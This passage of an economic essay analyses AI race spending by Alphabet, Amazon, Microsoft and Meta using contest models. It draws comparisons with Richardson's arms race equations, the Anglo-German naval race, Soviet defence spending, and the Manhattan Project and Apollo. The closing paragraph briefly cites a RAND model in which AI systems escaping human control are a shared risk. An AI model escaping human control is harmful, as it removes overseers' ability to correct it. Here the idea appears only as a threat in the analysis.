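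The calculation also wrongly assumes that all capital spending earns a return only if the company wins the race. Amazon Web Services had revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter, 39 per cent more than a year earlier, and an operating profit of $17.8 billion. Its customers include OpenAI and Meta, so some of Amazon's data centres earn money when a rival does well. Google Cloud had a backlog of $561 billion in orders. About a third of Amazon's capital spending in the quarter was outside the cloud business.

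Suppose that the companies recover a share s of their spending from ordinary customers, whoever wins. A dollar of spending then costs them only 1 − s, and the lottery formula becomes

X = (n − 1)V/[n(1 − s)].

The implied prize falls in proportion to the money at risk. It also depends on decisiveness, r, which nobody has measured for AI.

| Assumption about the four companies | Implied prize per year |
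|---|---|
| Lottery contest, no spending recovered | $967 billion |
| Lottery contest, half recovered | $483 billion |
| Lottery contest, three quarters recovered | $242 billion |
| Decisiveness of 0.5, no spending recovered | $1,933 billion |
| All-pay auction, no spending recovered | $725 billion |

Meta fits the first row better than Amazon. In April it had no cloud business to rent out its spare computing power, and it mostly has to recover its costs through its own products. Alphabet reported separate AI research expenses as the main part of a $7.7 billion operating loss in the third quarter, about a seventh of its capital spending. Neither figure isolates the cost of racing. Research and paying customers may use the same data centres, and part of the research would go ahead even without rivals.

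The companies may also believe the prize is much larger than any in the table. If each of them thought winning was worth $2 trillion a year, they would spend $1.5 trillion in total in a lottery contest without budget limits or risk aversion. At least three explanations fit the gap between this and $725 billion equally well, so we can't tell from the gap what is holding the companies back.

Each company might have a budget of about $181 billion. Or each might have constant absolute risk aversion strong enough that it would accept about $500 billion in cash instead of an even chance of the $2 trillion. Or a lead in spending might have less effect on the chance of winning, with a decisiveness of about 0.48. The explanations differ only in their predictions of what happens next, as the table shows.

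| What holds total spending at $725 billion | Total if the prize doubles | Total if each company gets $20 billion more |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | $725 billion | $805 billion |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | about $810 billion | $725 billion |
| Low decisiveness | $1,450 billion | $725 billion |

To tell how far funding and prospects each drive spending, one would have to observe how spending changes when a company receives unexpected money but its prospects stay the same, or the reverse. The 2026 spending forecasts don't offer such a test, because they rose while models improved, cloud orders grew, components became more expensive and investors provided more capital, all within a few months. The accounts do rule out the simplest budget limit, in which companies can spend only their own earnings.

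### Fear of spending too little

Executives at Alphabet and Meta have said that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of under-investing was dramatically greater than that of over-investing. He added that Alphabet could use any excess infrastructure for other things. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in being too slow.

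Later statements are similar. In April 2026, technology companies generally regarded investing too little as more dangerous than investing too much, according to 劉 (2026), in *拆解科技巨頭最新財報*, a report for a Taiwanese financial news site. That month, Zuckerberg raised Meta's spending while conceding that the company did not have "a very precise plan" for developing each of its AI products. In October, Jassy called the expansion a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and told analysts, "We can fund this plan," though he admitted that spreading the cost over 25 years would be more convenient.

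These statements could come from people who are indifferent to risk and expect a huge prize, or from cautious people who have a lot to lose. A company that fears for its existing business can reduce its risk by spending more, as a cautious favourite does in a contest. Pichai's remark compares the cost of unused buildings with the possible loss of Google's position in search. Executives asking shareholders to accept lower cash flow also have a reason to stress the danger of spending too little.

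AI developers' financing looks more cautious than their spending. Meta's directors wanted to raise money before the company needed it. CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026) explains that they also preferred shares to debt, partly because borrowing as much as Meta needed could hurt its credit rating. Alphabet sold new shares although it had $265 billion in hand. This resembles what economists call prudence. But a company that builds up reserves can keep spending for longer after a bad year, so this caution may prolong a race.

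Outside investors are more openly worried. In a US Federal Reserve survey completed in late October 2026, 87 per cent of respondents named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, citing concerns that included high share prices and complicated AI financing. Alphabet's shares fell 12 per cent in a day after its October results, their worst daily fall ever according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Spending was not the only cause, since slowing growth in search advertising also contributed. Investors were also afraid that Alphabet would fall behind if it spent too little. The company kept its 2026 forecast and still planned a significant increase for 2027.

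### Founders and lenders

Zuckerberg's attitude to risk matters more at Meta than that of the other shareholders, because he owns 13.4 per cent of the company but controls about 60.6 per cent of the votes. He told the directors' committee that he would not support a large sale of shares that reduced his voting power. In response, Meta plans to introduce a new class of nonvoting shares in January 2027. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, points out that Zuckerberg can use them to raise cash, buy companies or recruit AI researchers without weakening his control. Until then, his wish to keep control limits how much equity Meta can raise, even though investors might be willing to provide it.

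A founder's own risk aversion could hold spending down. Méndez (2026), in *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns*, puts Zuckerberg's wealth at about $240 billion. If four people in his position ran the four companies, each with logarithmic utility and 13.4 per cent of the costs and winnings, each one's share of a $967 billion prize would be about $130 billion, slightly more than half of their wealth. The formula for risk-averse contestants then gives total spending of 65 per cent of the prize, compared with 75 per cent for people indifferent to risk.

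If they instead compete once for a prize worth five times as much, spending drops to 39 per cent. Risk aversion could therefore reduce spending a great deal if founders treat the race as a single bet on their fortunes, but only a little if they see it as a series of smaller bets. Each founder's wealth is also safe in the example, but most of Zuckerberg's consists of Meta shares, which would lose value if Meta fell behind. That gives him another reason to spend.

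When a data-centre company fails, its lenders can take the building and equipment, but limited liability usually stops them from pursuing its shareholders for the rest of the debt. Under Meta's arrangement in Louisiana and Texas, outsiders finance four fifths of the cost, though Meta still owes them rent under its leases. As in the theory of default, limited liability raises spending above what the prize justifies only if lenders charge too little for the risk. CoreWeave's yield of 17.5 per cent suggests that some lenders were no longer undercharging by December 2026. Bondholders charged less when the tenant was strong. Over three months, spreads on bonds for one data centre leased to Amazon rose by 0.61 percentage points, compared with 2.90 for another leased to CoreWeave.

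Lenders price the risk that a borrower won't repay, but not the wider harm its AI might do. If an AI system caused a disaster, the developer's owners would lose at most their investment, and others would bear the rest of the damage. Even well-priced loans therefore leave developers with too little reason to avoid catastrophic risks.

### Owners of several rivals

Investors who own shares in competing AI companies can spread their risk, so they have less reason than a founder to worry about a gamble by any one company. Large index funds hold all four of the big companies, and some developers hold stakes in each other. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet owns part of SpaceX, which is also raising money for AI, and an unrealised loss on that stake contributed to Alphabet's $8.7 billion loss on its investments in the third quarter of 2026.

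But they also have less to gain from the race. The prize goes to one of their companies whoever wins, and they pay for all the spending. Suppose each company values a dollar of its rivals' profit at λ dollars of its own. Another dollar of spending raises its own chance of winning by Y/X² and lowers its rivals' chances by the same amount in total. It goes on spending until

(1 − λ)VY/X² = 1,

which for equal companies gives

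X = (1 − λ)(n − 1)V/n.

If each company valued its rivals' profits at half as much as its own, the four would spend about $363 billion instead of $725 billion. If each valued them equally, the companies would not race at all. Shared ownership can therefore reduce spending, but only when the shared owners can influence what the companies do. If they only supply money and leave the decisions to each company's managers, the companies still give their rivals' profits no weight (λ = 0), and shared ownership mainly makes capital easier to raise.

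Meta's outside shareholders have little such influence. They had no vote on the new shares because Zuckerberg could approve them alone (Geo News, *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained*, 2026). He also refused rules that would have ended his special voting rights after events such as his departure from the company. In October some shareholders sued to block the plan (Dina, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*, 2026). If they succeed, Meta will have to rely more on debt, or Zuckerberg will have to accept fewer votes in exchange for more money.

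## Public money as a limit on states, from naval races to AI

Governments can pay for a race in ways that companies can't. They can raise taxes, borrow for decades and, if they control their own currency, let inflation shrink what they owe. But someone has to vote for the money, so the most a state will spend may be far less than it could.

### Richardson's equations

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker, began modelling the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His work on arms races reached a wide audience only in 1960, after his death, according to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. If x and y are the military spending of two states, the model is

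dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h.

The left-hand sides are the rates at which spending rises. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's spending. Richardson called α and β "fatigue"; they measure how much the cost of a state's own weapons slows its spending. The constants g and h are grievances, which push spending up even when the rival has no weapons.

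Spending settles down if αβ is greater than kl. If the first state adds a pound, the second eventually adds l/β pounds in response, and the first then adds k/α pounds for each of those. Each round of responses is smaller than the last if the product of the two fractions, kl/(αβ), is below one, and larger if it is above one.

When the states are alike, each ends up spending g/(α − k). With g = 10, k = 0.4 and α = 0.5, that is 100. If fatigue falls slightly, to 0.45, spending doubles to 200, and at 0.4 it has no upper limit. More rivals also make a race harder to contain. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. For n identical states the condition becomes

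α > (n − 1)k,

so with k = 0.3 and α = 0.5 two states settle at 50 each, but three never settle.

In contest models, average total spending does not exceed the value of the prize, at least when contestants are indifferent to risk and pay their own costs. Richardson's model has no prize, so it has no such ceiling. He said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

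Fatigue also differs from a budget because it slows the growth of spending without setting a maximum. Economists have added limits, for example by including national income or assuming a fixed amount of resources. A firm limit on one state's spending is enough to stop the growth of both states' spending. Suppose k = l = 0.5, α = β = 0.4 and g = h = 10, so that spending would otherwise grow without limit. If one state can't spend more than 200, the other settles at (0.5 × 200 + 10)/0.4 = 275.

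Richardson considered another version, in which each state reacts to the gap between its rival's spending and its own. This race always settles, because a state closes the gap by spending more. Richardson judged this version inadequate because real arms races can keep escalating.

### The years before 1914

Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of the two continental alliances. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, gives his figures for each country. The table shows the totals for each alliance, and for Germany alone, in millions of pounds.

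| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Germany alone | Both alliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 63.1 | 199.2 |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 62.0 | 204.8 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 62.5 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 68.2 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 95.4 | 289.0 |

He assumed that both alliances had the same reaction and fatigue coefficients. Total spending should then grow each year by a fixed fraction of its excess over some starting level. The best fit is

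yearly increase = 0.73 × (total − 195).

For 1912 to 1913, when the total averaged about 264, this predicts an increase of 50.3, which exactly matches the actual increase. The 0.73 is an estimate of k − α, so on Richardson's reading the states' reactions to each other far outweighed the burden of paying.

The fit uses four points to estimate two numbers, so it is less impressive than it looks. Smith explains that spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry with political influence. Even a good estimate of α would be hard to interpret, because it might reflect either fatigue or how slowly officials adjust spending towards a target they have already chosen. Surveys of later research find little evidence of stable equations like Richardson's. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about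 the time both became nuclear powers.

### Did money end the naval race?

Richardson's table omits Britain, although its naval race with Germany is the one where money most plausibly decided the outcome. Under navy laws of 1898 and 1900, Germany aimed to build a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's, and in 1908 it started building four large warships a year. Britain responded in 1909 with a bigger programme. Its Liberal government raised taxes in the "People's Budget" to pay for warships and social reforms, and accepted a constitutional crisis to get the budget passed.

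By 1914 Britain had 45 modern battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. The historian Dirk Bönker judges in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) that the race was decided almost as soon as it started. Germany found it increasingly hard to raise revenue for ships, and German critics of the programme pointed to Britain's superior finances. Germany's national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, and its chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, resigned in 1909 after failing to get new taxes through parliament.

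However, Ferguson (1994) argues in *Public Finance and National Security* that Germany could have afforded to spend more on defence, and should have. The obstacle was political, because Prussian Conservatives and defenders of the federal states' rights together kept the central government's revenue low. Emperor Wilhelm II claimed in 1912 that his people would make any sacrifice for the armed forces, but some of his natural allies were among those who refused.

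Richardson's figures suggest that even this political ceiling could rise. German defence spending grew by 40 per cent in 1913 alone. By then, Russia's growing army had led Germany to put its own army ahead of its navy. Limited money thus helps to explain why Germany fell behind at sea, but it didn't reduce German arms spending as a whole. A state with several rivals can leave one race and spend more on another.

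Historians also disagree about how much the British and German navies were reacting to each other. According to 1914-1918-online, many historians of the Royal Navy now play down the German threat as an influence on British policy. Until after 1906, British planners worried more about France and Russia, and they had an empire to defend throughout. On that view, Britain would have done some of its naval spending even without a German fleet.

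### The Soviet defence burden

A runaway arms race can end in bankruptcy instead of war, and according to some accounts of the Cold War, this happened to the Soviet Union. The United States spent an average of 6.4 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) on defence between the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, according to *Ferguson's Law* (Ferguson, 2025). American intelligence thought the Soviet economy was roughly half as large, and an economy half the size would have to spend 12.8 per cent of its GDP to match American spending.

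In 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) raised its estimate of the Soviet defence burden from 6–8 per cent of national product to 11–13 per cent. The main reason was that Soviet weapons cost more to make than it had assumed, not that it had discovered more of them. The United States had therefore underestimated the race's burden on its rival by a factor of almost two. Contest models in which each side knows the other's budget assume much better information than the United States had.

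There is disagreement about whether the burden ended the contest. One view is that the American build-up under President Ronald Reagan in the 1980s forced Soviet leaders to give up a race they could no longer afford. But CIA estimates show Soviet military spending growing slowly from the mid-1970s, with no sharp rise in response to the build-up. Mikhail Gorbachev's cuts at the end of the 1980s were also part of reforms that went far beyond defence. The Soviet Union had by then carried a heavy burden for decades, so the cost probably drained the economy slowly rather than setting a fixed limit on what the state could spend.

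### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Defence budgets cover everything from pensions to submarines, so the cost of a single technical goal is easier to see in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon. Each cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009).

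The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, about 15 times the original estimate of $148 million, but the overrun didn't stop it. In February 1944 congressional leaders agreed to fund the project essentially without limit, though they knew almost nothing about it. At its peak the project accounted for only 1 per cent of federal spending, because the war had made the whole budget so large.

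Apollo was a bigger item in a peacetime budget, taking 2.2 per cent of federal spending in 1966. It cost a total of $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. Spending began to fall three years before the first landing, partly because the expensive development work comes early in such projects. It kept falling afterwards, and the programme ended after six landings. The country could bear spending 0.4 per cent of output, although The Planetary Society calls that level unsustainable, but the United States had much less reason to spend the money once it had won.

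### Public money for AI

Public commitments to AI are small compared with these programmes or with private spending. Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, list several made within a single year. China launched a national AI industry fund of $8 billion, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China set up an $11 billion technology fund, and the European Union announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. American private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times China's.

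Such announcements can't simply be added up, because they differ in how much new public money they contain. The European Commission said that its initial contribution would come from existing programmes. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China is largely state-owned, but as a bank it invests in the hope of a return.

American figures also need careful reading. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which supports chip factories and research, totalled nearly $280 billion, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. Of that, $79 billion was direct funding, and the other $200 billion was authorised spending that Congress still had to approve. In August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, but it paid with grants it had already awarded.

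President Donald Trump announced the $500 billion Stargate data-centre plan at the White House in January 2025, but the money was to come from companies and investors, including MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. Gulf states often take stakes in American projects as well as building their own data centres.

The next table compares some of these sums with annual GDP, taken as about $30 trillion for the United States, $19 trillion for China and €18 trillion for the European Union.

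| Spending | Amount | Share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | – | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year | $3 billion | 0.4% |
| CHIPS Act, direct funding over several years | $79 billion | 0.3% |
| EU gigafactories, over several years | €20 billion | 0.1% |
| China's national AI fund, over several years | $8 billion | 0.04% |
| Capital spending of four American companies, 2026 | $725 billion | 2.4% |

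The table leaves out secret military programmes, cheap loans and local governments' support for data centres, so it understates what states spend. Some of the companies' capital spending is abroad or has little to do with AI. But correcting for these problems would not easily close the gap. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about six times the share of American output that either historical programme took at its peak. Dreier calculates in *A new accounting for Apollo* that the share of GDP spent on the whole of Apollo would have been $641 billion in 2019. In a $30 trillion economy, that share would be about $900 billion, which the four companies would spend in 15 months at their 2026 rate.

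### Debt, legislatures or chips

Debt would probably not stop the United States government from racing on its own account. In 2024 it spent more on net interest (3.1 per cent of GDP) than on defence (3.0 per cent). Ferguson warns that a great power that spends more on debt than on defence for long risks ceasing to be one. Drawing on the Congressional Budget Office, he projects that interest will take 4.9 per cent of GDP by 2049 and defence 2.5 per cent.

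An AI programme on Apollo's scale would cost about $120 billion a year. If the government borrowed all of it at 4 per cent, each year's programme would add about $5 billion to annual interest payments, or 0.016 per cent of GDP. Debt matters more as a reason for legislators to refuse funding than as a physical limit on spending. American history gives some reason to doubt Ferguson's warning that a great power risks decline when it spends more on interest than on defence. Interest exceeded defence spending from 1790 to 1809 and again in the 1920s, and American power did not decline after either period. Ferguson does make an exception for countries that can cut their armed forces after a complete victory.

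Congress is a more likely obstacle. It agreed to fund Apollo only after the Soviet Union had put a man into space, and wartime secrecy shielded the Manhattan Project from normal scrutiny. In late 2026, bond investors expected the new Congress to restrict AI investment.

The European Union faces a tighter institutional limit. Spending 0.4 per cent of its output would cost about €72 billion a year, more than a third of the Union's annual budget, and its member states must agree unanimously on the multi-year limits to that budget. They could pay from national budgets or borrow together, as they did after the pandemic, but either option would need political agreement first.

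In China, the supply of chips would probably limit AI spending before money did. American export controls had already kept Tencent from spending all it planned to, and a larger state fund couldn't buy chips that companies are barred from selling to China. More money could still pay for Chinese chip factories, so the limit would weaken with time. Gulf states have plenty of money for their size but need American permission to buy advanced chips, so Washington can influence how fast they build. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia.

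### The state as financier

In the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the government itself was the contestant. It set the goal, paid for the work and was the customer for the result. In AI, states mostly support companies that also race against each other. Small public sums can then have large effects, depending on the form of support.

Suppose the government pays a fifth of every dollar that the four large companies spend on the race. In a lottery contest without budget limits, a dollar of spending then costs a company 80 cents, so total spending rises by a quarter, from $725 billion to about $906 billion. The companies pay as much as before, and the government pays the extra $181 billion. If the government gave them that $181 billion in fixed grants instead, companies held back by their budgets would spend all of it on the race, while risk-neutral companies with enough money would spend no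 more than they would without the grants.

A government contract for whoever builds the best system works differently because it raises the prize. If it added $100 billion to the value of winning, the four companies together would spend another $75 billion.

Public accounts are more likely to understate guarantees than any other form of support. If a government promises to repay part of what a failed developer owes, lenders no longer need to charge for that part of the risk. If the four companies borrowed everything they spent, losers defaulted on half their debt and the government covered all the lenders' losses, total spending would rise from 75 to 104 per cent of the value of the prize, by the earlier formula for contestants who default. The government would pay almost nothing at first but owe 39 per cent of the prize's value when the race ended. The example is extreme, since the large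 companies still fund most of their spending from earnings. Guarantees would matter more to developers that depend on outside money. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance chips, but she withdrew the remark after criticism.

### Fear of losing

A cautious government with much to lose may spend more to protect itself, and governments have often done so. The Congressional Research Service attributes political support for the Manhattan Project and Apollo to a perceived threat. By contrast, funding for American energy research in the 1970s peaked at 0.1 per cent of GDP. President Jimmy Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", but the threat was mainly economic and the goals were less clear.

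The United States funded Apollo "like a race it had to win", according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing, while Artemis, the current American programme to return to the Moon, is projected to cost about $105 billion up to a first landing in 2028. The difference suggests that racing raised spending but doesn't prove it, because Apollo also had to develop much of its technology from nothing. A government may also spend heavily because it hopes for a large prize, and it is impossible to tell from its budget alone which motive is stronger.

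In Richardson's model, fear raises the reaction coefficient k. If k rises above the fatigue coefficient, a race that had settled starts to grow again, although neither state has become richer or more aggressive. Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

A government that is afraid but can't raise more money may go to war instead. German generals argued in 1914 that Russia would complete its armaments within two or three years and that Germany should fight while it still had a chance. Ferguson concluded in a 1994 article that higher German military spending might have made war less likely. Not all historians would give the budget so much weight, but his argument is a reason not to assume that limiting spending reduces danger.

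The same problem arises in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper that models the race between the United States and China. In its simplest game, cooperation would bring both countries the highest growth, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The possibility of a decisive new weapon or a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as AI systems that escape human control or spread to dangerous users. Fear can then restrain a government, because it fears the technology itself and not only its rival's lead.
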